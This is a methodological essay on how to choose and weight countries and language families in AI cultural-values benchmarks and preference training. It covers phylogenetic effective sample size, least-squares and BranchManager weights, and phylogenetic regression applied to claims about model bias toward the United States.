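|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | D | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | F | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | C | 4 | 34 |
| 5 | E | 3 | 37 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 38 |

The first three picks cover 30 of the tree's 38 units. A sample of A, C and B would cover only 15, because A covers 10, C adds 4 and B adds 1. When the tree is known, this step-by-step rule always gives the greatest total length for the number of societies chosen.

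When societies tie, the builder can choose between them on practical grounds. All six would add 10 units at the first step, so the builder could start with the cheapest to survey or the most populous. If costs differ widely, the builder can divide each society's new branch by its cost. At step 4, C adds 4 units and E adds 3, but if C costs twice as much, E adds more branch for the money. When costs vary, the rule no longer guarantees the best total, so it's worth also comparing a few complete samples.

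The rule's main failing is that it ignores how many people belong to a culture. F gets a place at step 3 whether it has 400 members or 400 million. This matters most on a world scale, because many languages are isolates, which have no known relatives and so each count as a whole family. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) worked with 215 language families in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*. If all of them joined at one root of the same depth, the rule would give every family a place before any received a second. With twenty places and ties broken at random, Indo-European would have a 9% chance of appearing, even though more than two fifths of the world's people speak its languages.

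### How AI researchers choose languages

Most builders of multilingual benchmarks have not used such rules. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 benchmarks covering 219 languages from 29 families. Eighty-three of the languages are Indo-European, and languages from South America and Oceania are almost absent.

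Selection often begins with what models can or cannot already do. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses six languages, including Chinese, which was added to a core set as an exception to broaden the range. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) began with languages that are scarce in a large collection of web text, then aimed for varied families, scripts and regions. Nine of the nineteen languages it lists are Indo-European, and only one, Amharic, is listed under Africa. The effective number of families is about 3.6.

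Ploeger and colleagues propose choosing languages by how much their grammars differ. They calculate the distance between every pair of languages using Grambank, a database that records grammatical features such as whether a language has definite articles. They then add languages to the sample by one of two rules. MaxSum adds the language with the greatest total distance from those already chosen, which favours unusual languages. MaxMin adds the language whose nearest neighbour in the sample is furthest away, which avoids near duplicates.

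They don't use language families to choose the sample because a third of the languages in Grambank have their closest grammatical match in a different family. Twenty languages drawn from different families shared, on average, 65% of their grammatical features with each other. Choosing the languages with MaxSum lowered this to 55%.

The choice of languages can greatly change a benchmark's result. In one test, models sorted Bible verses by topic in 1,506 languages. XLM-R Large averaged 10.1 over all the languages, but it scored 59.7 on the twenty that researchers most often use in samples they call diverse. It scored 13.6 on the twenty languages chosen by MaxMin and 5.9 on the twenty chosen by MaxSum, so MaxSum is better suited to estimating how badly a model might do than how well it does on average.

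These selection rules can be applied to values, but not with grammatical distances. Ploeger and colleagues point out that grammar databases contain no cultural information, and there is no reason to expect a language's word order to predict what its speakers think they owe their parents. The method accepts any table of distances, so a builder could convert a proximity matrix into distances by subtracting each number from 1.

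A benchmark that tests models can also use distances between countries' survey answers to balance its sample. Using these distances to study the answers themselves would be circular, but that problem matters much less here because the benchmark measures the model's error and uses the answers only as the standard for comparison.

A diverse list of languages also does not guarantee diverse content. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of dataset-language pairs used material translated from English. A test translated into twenty unrelated languages may still cover the same situations in every language, all thought of by an American author.

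### Whether random sampling is enough

Ember and her co-authors argue that researchers should draw societies at random from the fullest list available. Every society then has the same chance of selection, so the results apply to the whole list even if the researcher stops after 20 or 40 cases. Taking one society from each culture area gives societies unequal chances, which distorts estimates of how common a custom is. It also depends on where the area boundaries are drawn, and Ember and her co-authors cite evidence that social structure doesn't consistently follow Murdock's regions.

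In *Sampling and Samples*, White (1990) had defended the Standard Sample, which he helped create, against a similar argument. He replied that random draws pick many similar societies in places such as Bantu-speaking Africa, so researchers spend effort on cases that add little. He conceded that researchers who take only one society per area can't calculate how much societies vary within that area.

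Ploeger and colleagues' results test both arguments, although they did not design their study to do so. For the Bible-verse task, they drew twenty languages ten times at random and ten times distributed evenly across language families. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across each set of ten draws.

| Model | Average over all languages | Random draws: average (spread) | Draws by family: average (spread) |
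|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 13.7 | 14.3 (1.7) | 12.7 (1.2) |
| XLM-R Base | 11.0 | 13.0 (2.9) | 9.7 (1.9) |
| XLM-R Large | 10.1 | 12.4 (3.3) | 8.6 (2.1) |
| Glot500-m | 14.4 | 16.8 (3.6) | 10.8 (1.7) |

Drawing by family gave steadier results for all four models, as White's argument predicts. But its averages were lower than those for the full list, because small families were overrepresented and the models presumably did worse on their languages. Ember and her co-authors warn about this distortion. The averages from random draws were too high, probably by chance, since there were only ten draws. In a separate test of translation into English from 89 languages, drawing by family reduced the spread from 3.3 points to 1.2 and gave almost exactly the right average.

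Both sides therefore have a point, and how much each one matters depends on which average the builder wants to estimate. An average that counts every lineage equally is meant to give small families more influence, so the lower figures would not be an error for a builder who wants that average. A builder who wants the average over a list of countries can still sample by family for precision, then correct the shares with weights.

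Simple random sampling is too risky with only twenty places. Twenty drawn at random from the 92 countries and territories in the Integrated Values Survey would include none of the four in sub-Saharan Africa about 37% of the time.

### Filling twenty country places

None of these designs allows for the limits that dataset builders face, such as a shortage of raters or a country with no recent survey. The following procedure combines parts of several designs and has not been tested as a whole:

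1. List the countries that have a recent survey to check the new data against, and note which regions the list lacks.
2. Set a minimum adult population, a minimum number of available raters and a maximum cost per country, then remove the countries that fail.
3. Reserve places for the largest populations, so that small families cannot crowd them out.
4. Give one place to each language family that is still missing.
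5. Bring every large region up to at least two places.
6. Fill the remaining places by tree length, breaking ties by cost.
7. If a country drops out, replace it with a close relative from the same region, and publish the change.

The last step follows Murdock and White, who allowed researchers to substitute another society from the same area, such as the Okinawans for the Japanese.

The table applies the procedure to the 92 countries and territories in the values survey, with a minimum of five million adults. It leaves out limits on raters and cost because these depend on the builder's supplier and budget. The regions are sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia, East Asia, South-East Asia, Latin America, and Europe together with the English-speaking countries.

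| Reason for inclusion | Countries | Places |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 million people | Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, United States | 7 |
| Family still missing | Egypt, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey, Vietnam | 7 |
| Region with only one place | Ethiopia, Mexico | 2 |
| Long branch still missing | Greece, Kenya, Myanmar, Russia | 4 |

If Nigeria is counted as Niger-Congo, seven of the twenty countries have an Indo-European main language, and the effective number of language families is about 5.9, compared with 2.0 for PLURAL. The sample also has three countries in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with one in PLURAL.

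The method also has drawbacks. The population minimum excludes Georgia and Mongolia, which removes two language families from the sample. The sample has no country from Central Asia or Oceania, and Egypt is its only Arabic-speaking country. Reserving places for large populations brings in both India and Pakistan, which have closely related main languages and a long shared history. A builder could skip that step if only lineages matter, or might reserve more places if the aim is to represent living people.

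The final four places are the most debatable, because they depend on how linguists date or count the branches within each family. With a different tree, the Philippines might take Greece's place. Because of borrowing from China, the East Asian cultures in the sample also overlap more than the number of families suggests.

The list could change further if a builder can't recruit enough raters in some countries. Myanmar is the only country in the survey whose main language is from the Burmese branch, so if too few raters were available there, its place would have to go to a country from another branch.

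## Weighting related cultures and finding the effective sample size

A builder who already has data from many related countries can keep all of it and give each related country less weight. Macklin-Cordes and Round illustrate this with four languages that have 18, 20, 22 and 40 consonants. The first three are closely related to each other and only distantly related to the fourth. The plain mean is 25, but it counts one of the tree's two main branches three times. Giving the three close relatives weights of 0.2 each and the fourth language a weight of 0.4 raises the mean to 28.

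The same weights work for percentages, because a percentage is a mean of ones and zeros. In the example, the three related languages usually put the verb last and the fourth does not, so weighting lowers the share of verb-last languages from 75% to 60%.

### Deriving the weights

Macklin-Cordes and Round assume these weights for illustration. Generalised least squares, a standard method for finding the weighted average with the smallest sampling variance, produces the same weights if each pair of the three relatives has a correlation of 0.5.

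Suppose every country's score has the same variance, s². Let V be the table of correlations between countries, where each country's correlation with itself is 1, and let w be the list of weights, which add up to 1. The variance of the weighted average is then s² × wᵀVw. The term wᵀVw is the sum of the two countries' weights multiplied by their correlation, over every ordered pair of countries, including each country paired with itself.

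At the minimum, moving a little weight from one country to another leaves the variance unchanged. This is only possible if every country is equally strongly tied to the weighted average, which means that Vw has the same value for every country. Solving for the weights gives:

w = V⁻¹1 ÷ (1ᵀV⁻¹1)

The final 1 in V⁻¹1 is a list of ones, so V⁻¹1 is the list of row totals of the inverse of V, and 1ᵀV⁻¹1 is the sum of those totals. With these weights, the variance of the average is s² ÷ (1ᵀV⁻¹1). The average of n independent scores has variance s² ÷ n, so 1ᵀV⁻¹1 is the effective sample size.

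If the countries fall into separate groups, the calculation needs no matrix software. In a group of m countries where every pair has correlation r, each country gets a raw weight of 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). The raw weights across all groups add up to the effective sample size.

Suppose a model scores 60, 62 and 64 in three countries with a correlation of 0.8, and 40 in a country unrelated to them:

1. Each related country has a raw weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 0.385.
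2. The unrelated country has a raw weight of 1.
3. The raw weights add up to about 2.15, so the four countries are worth 2.15 independent ones.
4. Dividing by that total gives final weights of about 0.179 for each related country and 0.464 for the other.
5. The weighted mean is about 51.8, compared with a plain mean of 56.5.

The chosen correlation affects both the average and its precision. The last column gives the effective sample size for the plain mean of 56.5, which ignores the correlation.

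| Correlation among the three | Their combined weight | Weighted mean | Effective size, weighted | Effective size, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 56.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 54% | 51.8 | 2.15 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Equal weights for countries and equal weights for lineages are therefore the two ends of one scale. Weighting countries equally is right if related countries are no more alike than unrelated ones, and weighting lineages equally is right if related countries are identical. Least squares gives an average between the two, which depends on how alike related countries are on the question asked.

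That correlation is the phylogenetic signal times the countries' proximity. If the three countries have a proximity of 0.9, the signal for women's employment gives a correlation of 0.8, while the signal for confidence in institutions gives a correlation of 0.06 and a weighted mean of 56.0. But weighting a benchmark requires the signal in the model's scores, which may differ from the signal in people's values. Four countries are far too few to estimate that signal in the scores.

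With enough data, the model can estimate how much language families matter. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, analysed the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds in 1,182 languages. Letting each family have its own average lowered the estimated mean by about 0.5 standard deviations for speakers and 0.3 for sounds, both on a logarithmic scale, because large families counted for less and languages without known relatives counted for more.

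The formula can also produce negative weights. Suppose country B has a correlation of 0.6 with both A and C, which are unrelated to each other. A and C then get weights of 0.67 each and B gets −0.33, so a better score in B would lower the average. This can't happen when the correlations come from a single family tree whose branches all end at the same date, but it can when a builder adds geography or averages over several languages. Few people would accept a negative weight in a published score. Requiring every weight to be zero or more lowers the effective sample size only slightly here, from 2.14 to 2.

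### How many cultures an average is worth

The effective sample size belongs to an average, not to a dataset, so different weights on the same countries give different figures. For any weights that add up to 1, it is:

nₑ = 1 ÷ (wᵀVw)

With equal weights, this becomes n² divided by the sum of every entry in V. In the four-country example, three countries have pairwise correlations of 0.8 and the fourth is unrelated, so the entries add up to 8.8 and the plain mean has an effective sample size of 16 ÷ 8.8, or about 1.8 countries. If one of the three related countries has 75% of the population, the other two have 10% and 5%, and the unrelated country has 10%, the effective sample size of the population-weighted mean is only 1.3. This makes the population-weighted mean very weak evidence about cultures in general, though that isn't a flaw if the figure is meant to describe people.

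Adding countries can make a plain mean less precise. One country from the related group and one unrelated country give an effective sample size of 2. Adding two more related countries lowers it to 1.8, and adding nine instead lowers it to about 1.5, because the group makes up more of the average. Least-squares weights prevent this loss, but the gain from each new related country soon becomes very small. With ten related countries, the weighted mean has an effective sample size of 2.22, and it stays below 2.25 however many are added.

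Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, proves that a similar ceiling applies to any family tree on which a trait drifts at random. The effective sample size can't exceed kT ÷ t, where k is the number of branches that leave the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the present. In Ané's examples, 25 plant species have an effective sample size of 5.54 for estimating the flower size of their common ancestor, and 49 mammal species have an effective sample size of only 6.11. In both trees, 15 well-chosen species gave nearly the maximum. A dataset builder who has covered the main branches should therefore spend the remaining budget on new lineages, or on better data from those already included, before adding more relatives.

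Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, points out that this measure covers only the information the data give about an average, and proposes another for how much distinct information they contain. The second measure is based on how much of each species' variation we cannot predict from the other species. By that measure, the four countries have an effective sample size of 2.4 instead of 2.15.

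Biologists also use other definitions. *A phylogenetic approach for weighting genetic sequences* (De Maio, Alekseyenko and colleagues, 2021) counts two sequences as 1.5 if half of their characters have stayed unchanged since their common ancestor. For two countries with a correlation of 0.5, the least-squares figure is 1.33 and Bartoszek's is 1.75. All of these definitions are valid, but a builder who reports an effective sample size should name the formula. The least-squares definition is the one that applies to the precision of an average score.

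Some benchmark designers already report effective sample sizes to account for repeated runs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran the same short scenarios many times on each model, and the answers hardly varied. It therefore reports an effective sample size of 214 to 296 for each model, although each gave between 6,338 and 11,200 raw responses. The same reasoning applies to countries, but their correlation is much harder to measure because a country's history can't be repeated.

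### Twenty countries under different assumptions

The table shows the effective sample size of an average over PLURAL's twenty countries (four zones of three and four of two) under several assumed correlations. Pairs not mentioned have a correlation of zero. The correlations are illustrative, not estimates from PLURAL or any survey.

| Assumed correlations | Effective size, equal weights | Effective size, least-squares weights |
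|---|---|---|
| 0.5 within each zone | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.8 within each zone | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 within each zone, and 0.3 between countries in different European or English-speaking zones | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 within each language family | 3.6 | 7.2 |

For the sample in the first row, V has 32 entries for pairs within a zone, counting each pair in both directions. The entries of V therefore add up to 20 + 32 × 0.5 = 36, and 400 ÷ 36 is about 11.1. If the correlation within zones were 1, the sum would be 52 and the result would be 7.7, which is the effective number of zones from the audit. The effective number of groups is the special case in which members of a group are exact copies and the groups are unrelated.

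In the third row, a modest correlation of 0.3 between the four European and English-speaking zones lowers the effective sample size of the plain mean by almost five countries. Raising the correlation within every zone from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it by less. The link between zones has this much effect because eleven of the twenty countries are in those four zones, so it applies to 45 pairs of countries.

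Weighting helps most when one group dominates. Across the eight zones it makes almost no difference, because the sample is already balanced by zone. In the last row it doubles the effective sample size by cutting the combined weight of the fourteen Indo-European countries from 70% to 26%. Weights therefore add little to a sample balanced on the right grouping, but may help a lot if the builder chose the wrong one.

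No single row is correct for PLURAL, because the signal differs between questions. A careful builder would publish a range. For a plain mean, it might well run from about 4 to 11, and even 11 is far below 20.

### Two averages based on family trees

Geneticists have two well-known ways to turn a family tree into weights. The first, which Stephen Altschul, Raymond Carroll and David Lipman published in 1989, is the least-squares mean with correlations taken from the tree. Stone and Sidow (2007) thought this method gave too much weight to outliers, so they proposed the second, BranchManager, in *Constructing a meaningful evolutionary average at the phylogenetic center of mass*.

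The two methods differ in what they estimate. If a trait drifts at random along the tree, the Altschul-Carroll-Lipman mean is the best estimate of its value in the common ancestor at the root. BranchManager instead estimates the trait's value at every point on every branch and averages over the whole tree. Each new branch adds to the total length, so the average moves towards the part of the tree with the most branches.

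On a tree where Altschul-Carroll-Lipman gives the four languages the weights above, BranchManager weights the distant language at 0.30 instead of 0.40. The average number of consonants is then 26, compared with 28 for Altschul-Carroll-Lipman and 25 for the plain mean.

The gap widens as the tree becomes more lopsided. Stone and Sidow show that when one species stands apart from many relatives on a tree of this shape, its Altschul-Carroll-Lipman weight never falls below one third, no matter how many relatives the sample includes. In their example with eleven HIV samples, the most isolated sample has a weight of 0.34 under that method and 0.17 under BranchManager.

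That behaviour makes the older method sensitive to the earliest splits in a tree, which linguists know least about. Suppose nineteen related cultures all separated 1,000 years ago, and a twentieth split from their common line at an earlier, uncertain date.

| Date of the earlier split | Twentieth culture's weight, plain mean | BranchManager | Altschul-Carroll-Lipman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 years ago | 5% | 5% | 17% |
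| 2,000 years ago | 5% | 8% | 34% |
| 5,000 years ago | 5% | 16% | 45% |

An uncertain date can therefore move the twentieth culture's weight by 27 percentage points under Altschul-Carroll-Lipman, but by only 11 under BranchManager. If the culture belongs to a different language family, linguists usually can't date the split. Joining every family at a single root avoids choosing between theories, but the analyst still has to decide how far back to put the root.

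Stone and Sidow treat the heavy weight on an outlier as a defect, and it may be one for their purpose of summarising a set of related sequences. But someone who wants to know how a model would perform in an unfamiliar lineage may want to give a lot of weight to a culture with no known relatives. The least-squares mean is useful for this. It estimates a score for the ancestral society, which nobody needs, but it also estimates the expected score for a new culture unrelated to those in the sample, provided the assumed correlations are roughly right. BranchManager is better for summarising the cultures already in the dataset.

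Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend using both methods and comparing the results. Of their 216 Australian languages, 72.7% make a certain distinction between consonants. Averaged over the 100 trees, weighting raises this figure to 76.1% with Altschul-Carroll-Lipman and lowers it to 70.5% with BranchManager, so the result of correcting for ancestry depends on the method. The Altschul-Carroll-Lipman figure also varied three times as much between trees, although its standard deviation was still less than one percentage point. A tree of the whole world would probably give less stable results.

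Neither method accounts for borrowing, because both use only the tree. The general least-squares formula can account for it if the builder adds a geographic or colonial matrix to V, but this may produce the negative weights described above.

Some biologists use a cruder rule that needs no tree. For each sequence, they count the sequences whose similarity to it meets some threshold, including itself, and give it a weight of one over that count. For the four countries in the scoring example, a threshold just below 0.8 gives a mean of 51.0, and one just above it gives 56.5. *Phylogenetic Weighting Does Little to Improve the Accuracy of Evolutionary Coupling Analyses* notes that the right threshold isn't obvious. It also found that weights did little to help identify parts of a protein that evolve together. That task concerns associations instead of averages, but the finding shows that a principled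 set of weights may not make a result more accurate.

### Reporting a benchmark score

Each average measures something different, so a benchmark should report several, with an interval for each. The table reuses the scores of 60, 62, 64 and 40 and the populations given above. We assume that each country's score has a standard error of 1.5 points because the number of test items is limited, that each country has its own items, and that true scores vary between cultures with a standard deviation of 10 points.

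| Weights | What the average describes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal by country | The four listed countries | 56.5 | ± 1.5 |
| By population | People in the four countries | 58.4 | ± 2.2 |
| Least squares, correlation 0.8 | Human cultures in general | 51.8 | ± 13.5 |

The last interval is much wider because it includes uncertainty from the choice of countries as well as items. Adding items would barely narrow it. If the analyst treated the four countries as independent and used the plain mean, the interval would be about ± 10 around 56.5, which is too narrow and centred too high. Even ± 13.5 understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the standard deviation and correlation were known. The builder should recalculate the last row with lower and higher correlations, and publish the matrix so that others can do the same.

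*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily intervals for different questions get mixed up. It tested whether the countries involved affect how often 24 language models refuse requests to take power from someone. Models had somewhat lower odds of refusing when the American side would lose power than when the Chinese side would. The odds ratio was 0.88 when every model counted equally and 0.90 when models were weighted by usage, but only the second result was statistically significant.

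The interval for the usage-weighted result came from resampling the prompts while keeping the models fixed, whereas the equal-weight analysis treated the 24 models as a sample from a larger population. The usage-weighted result therefore isn't better evidence about language models in general. Martorell and colleagues also report that one model held 40% of the usage weight, so the effective sample size was only 5.3 models. Reporting the effective sample size beside a weighted result is good practice for countries too. When one country holds that much of the weight, the builder should also report the average without it.

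Intervals should also account for data that several countries share. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), several countries' scores depend on the same languages. Each of its 10,000 resamples therefore uses one draw of a language's answers for all the countries that speak it, so an unusual draw in Spanish affects every Spanish-speaking country. The study also repeats its analysis after averaging countries that have the same combination of languages. Its list of countries stays fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of countries.

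Other weights are possible, but calling them "inclusive" wouldn't explain what they do. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes population weights, equal weights and inverse weights. Inverse weights are proportional to one minus each group's population share, so they favour small groups, but small groups can be closely related. In the four-country example, the three related countries would get 70% of the total weight, and the average would be 55.9. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) measures a language's economic footprint from the output of the countries where it is official and the share of people there who speak it. Weighting by this footprint would suit a company estimating demand, but it would give speakers in poor countries very little influence.

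An average cannot replace the scores for each country or language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall average but was not the best model in 36 of 91 languages. Whichever weights the benchmark used, the average would mislead a developer choosing a model for one of those 36 languages.

### Using the weights in training

Developers can also use these weights when training a model on raters' choices between replies. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the training objective by the rater's weight, divided by the number of comparisons that rater made. Without that division, someone who rated 200 pairs would count ten times as much as someone with the same weight who rated 20. Even if weighting people by lineage works, it may still be unfair.

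Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested weights of this kind for demographic groups instead of lineages. They used PRISM's raters and aimed to represent adults in the United States. In one version they drew a panel of 145 raters that matched the population on seven attributes, such as age, religion and education, and trained only on the panel's preferences. In the other they kept every rater and weighted each by their chance of being selected for such a panel. They then judged the models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had written. The panel version ranked first under all six methods of combining the judgments, and the weighted version did better than a model trained without weights.

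This suggests that weighting helps, but less than a balanced group of raters does. Sana and colleagues conclude that developers should recruit representative raters when they collect preferences instead of correcting for imbalance afterwards. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because they chose the panel from raters who had already taken part. They also prove that the weighted objective equals the average over all possible panels, but they drew only one panel for their main experiments, so some of its advantage could be luck. The panel's quotas covered demographic attributes such as age and religion but not country, so it included raters from several countries and wasn't guaranteed to match the population's culture.

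Results from weighting languages in training data are less encouraging. *XDoGE* (2025) compared training on equal amounts of text in six languages with training on two sets of weights learned from smaller models. Average accuracy rose from 40.7% to 41.0% with one set and fell to 39.6% with the other. Portuguese gained 1.5 percentage points with the first and lost 8 with the second. Neither set used lineages, but the results show that the choice of weights can strongly affect training. Weighting language families equally would have given half the text, instead of a sixth, to Basque, the only one of the six languages that isn't Indo-European.

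Large weights on thinly sampled cultures also amplify noise. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 raters in each of twelve related countries and 50 in a country from another lineage. If each lineage gets half the weight, each of those 50 raters counts 240 times as much as each of the other 12,000. For a yes/no preference, the 12,050 raters then provide only about as much information as 199 equally weighted raters, before allowing for similarity between the twelve countries. A few careless or unusual people among the 50 could noticeably change the model's behaviour.

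Capping the weights is a common remedy, which Sana and colleagues mention. A cap of ten times the average would raise the effective number of raters from 199 to about 5,300, but it would also cut the smaller lineage's share from 50% to 8%, undoing most of the correction. A developer who caps weights should report the resulting shares, because the intended ones no longer describe the training data.

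Least squares can instead account for the noise by adding each score's error variance to its diagonal entry in V. In the four-country example, suppose the standard deviation between cultures is 10 points, the unrelated country's score has a standard error of 10 points, and the other scores have almost no error. The unrelated country's weight then falls from 46% to 30%, and the average rises from 51.8 to about 55.3. This is the most precise estimate available, but it gives the least influence to the cultures that researchers have studied least. Recruiting more people from those cultures is a better solution where the budget allows it.

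Synthetic data can hide how few people a dataset represents. PLURAL has about 25,000 training examples for each country, but they come from only 100 people, or about 250 per person. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each country they tested, so they needed no weights between countries. If a developer trained one model on all twenty countries and gave each language family equal weight, Japan's 100 respondents would have as much influence as the 1,400 from Indo-European countries. Generating more examples from the same 100 people would make the Japanese data look larger without adding anyone else's views.

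## Testing claims that compare countries

Weights can correct an average for overlap between countries, but many of the best-known findings about culture and AI are correlations. One example is the claim that a language model agrees less with a country's people the further their culture is from that of the United States. In such findings, as in Tylor's tables, a cluster of related countries can make a coincidence look like a pattern.

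### The claim about distance from the United States

The best-known evidence comes from *Which Humans?*, a 2023 preprint by Atari, Xue and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated an agreement score by correlating GPT's answers with the average human answers across 262 variables. Across the 49 nations for which cultural distance from the United States was available, the correlation between that distance and the agreement scores was −0.70.

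They checked this result in three ways. A rank correlation was almost the same, at −0.72. A multilevel model with random intercepts, meant to account for geography, still showed a highly significant link. Finally, agreement was higher in nations with a higher Human Development Index (0.85), higher income per person (0.85) and wider internet access (0.69).

The model they tested is long out of date, but later ones seem to lean the same way. In an interview for IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), Atari reported that repeating the analysis with newer models and in Spanish left the results largely unchanged. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that its models matched the United States far more closely than any other country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Wherever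 their developers were based, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan is harder to explain by closeness to the United States alone.

These studies mostly concern a model's default answers, which can be American even if the model can describe what people elsewhere think. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the survey positions of 40 countries. The models placed the countries accurately but were unreliable about how values had changed. Results for moral values are less favourable. UMass Amherst (2026) announced a follow-up by Atari and others, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. According to PsyPost, the models underestimated the moral values of non-Western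 populations even when prompted in local languages.

### What the correlation could mean

The distance scale comes from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* explains that they calculated it from earlier rounds of the World Values Survey, so both sides of the correlation come from the same survey programme. If GPT answered every question exactly as the average American does, its agreement with Pakistan would equal America's agreement with Pakistan, and agreement would fall with distance almost by definition. Much of the correlation may therefore show only that GPT's answers resemble those of Americans.

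The correlation between cultural distance and agreement needs no correction for relatedness among nations if it is only used to describe the nations surveyed. It does need the correction if someone uses it to predict how a model will do in a nation outside the sample, or to argue that cultural distance itself lowers agreement.

In Atari and colleagues' figures, agreement follows wealth and development more closely than cultural distance. They read this as evidence of a bias towards societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD"). But it could also mean that agreement is highest with countries whose people write most of the text online, whatever their culture. Bromham and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed claims that infectious disease shapes culture. Across up to 50 countries, the links between disease and authoritarianism or democracy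 were weak or absent once they accounted for relatedness and geographic distance between countries. Disease also explained collectivism no better than climate, biodiversity or population size did.

The amount of evidence the 49 nations provide depends on how strongly related nations resemble each other on both variables. When testing a correlation, the overlap in evidence between two countries is roughly the product of their correlations on the two variables. If related countries have a correlation of 0.8 on both, the overlap is 0.64. If they are alike on only one variable, the overlap is zero and an ordinary test is sound.

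Suppose 48 nations fall into eight groups of six, with correlations of 0.8 between nations in the same group on both variables. The 48 nations then provide about as much evidence as 48² ÷ (48 + 48 × 5 × 0.64), or 11, independent ones. For a correlation of −0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.82 to −0.52 with 49 independent nations, and from about −0.91 to −0.2 with 11. The correlation would stop being statistically significant if the sample provided only as much evidence as eight or fewer independent nations.

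### Comparing differences between relatives

In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a solution that keeps every observation. Macklin-Cordes and Round explain that two sister species share the same history until they split, so their scores are not independent. But the difference between their scores arose entirely after the split, on branches that no other comparison uses. Felsenstein's method analyses these differences, called phylogenetically independent contrasts, instead of the scores.

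Take four invented countries. A and B separated 2 time units ago, as did C and D, and the two pairs separated 10 units ago. Their cultural distances from the United States are 10, 14, 40 and 44, and a model's agreement scores are 70, 72, 50 and 52. The method then works as follows:

1. Subtract one sister's scores from the other's on both variables.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the total branch length between the two sisters, because random drift makes longer-separated countries differ more. For A and B, this is √(2 + 2) = 2.
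3. Replace each pair with its estimated ancestor, whose score is the average of the two. (When the branches differ in length, the shorter one gets more weight.)
4. Lengthen the ancestor's branch to allow for error in that estimate. The extra length is the product of the two branches divided by their sum, here 2 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.
5. Repeat up the tree, so that four countries give three contrasts.
6. Fit a line through the contrasts that passes through zero, because the direction of each subtraction is arbitrary.

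| Comparison | Difference in distance | Difference in agreement | Divisor | Contrast in distance | Contrast in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D minus C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second pair minus first | 30 | −20 | 4.24 | 7.07 | −4.71 |

Across the four countries, the ordinary correlation between agreement and distance is −0.97, which would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The correlation for the contrasts is −0.78, which would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Agreement falls with distance between the two pairs but rises with distance within each pair. The four scores therefore reflect one old split that fits the claim and two recent splits that go against it.

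### Regression with related errors

Alan Grafen's phylogenetic regression of 1989 reaches the same answer by another route. It starts from the usual equation:

agreement = α + β × distance + error

Ordinary regression assumes that each country's error, the part of its score that the line does not predict, is independent of every other country's. Phylogenetic regression treats the errors of related countries as correlated. A and B shared 8 of their 10 units of history, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The errors of countries in different pairs have a correlation of 0.

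The analyst then chooses α and β to minimise eᵀV⁻¹e, where e is the list of errors and V the table of their correlations. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, so if the line misses A and B by one point each, the sum is 2 whatever the direction of the misses. With a correlation of 0.8, eᵀV⁻¹e is 1.1 if both misses go the same way, because related countries probably share a cause, and 10 if they go in opposite directions, because related countries should not differ that much. In the example, the estimated slope moves from −0.65 under ordinary regression to −0.51, the same slope that the contrasts give.

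Macklin-Cordes and Round note that the two methods are equivalent when traits drift at random and every split in the tree has two branches. Grafen's method suits cultures better because it also works with other models of change and with incomplete trees.

V describes the regression's errors, not the scores. If a predictor fully explains why related countries have similar scores, their errors are uncorrelated and ordinary regression is sound. An analyst therefore has to check whether related countries also have similar residuals. Clustering of agreement scores by language family does not by itself show that a regression is wrong.

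### Models with several kinds of relatedness

A single tree leaves out borrowing between neighbours. Claessens and colleagues handled this with a multilevel model, a regression with separate terms for different sources of variation. For each nation i:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ + gᵢ + eᵢ

Here y is the outcome and x the predictor. The term u is an effect of language ancestry, g is an effect of location, and e is whatever is particular to the nation. The analyst supplies a proximity matrix for language, so that nations with closely related languages must have similar values of u. The values of g are constrained in much the same way, using each nation's latitude and longitude. The model then estimates the size of each effect and the slope β.

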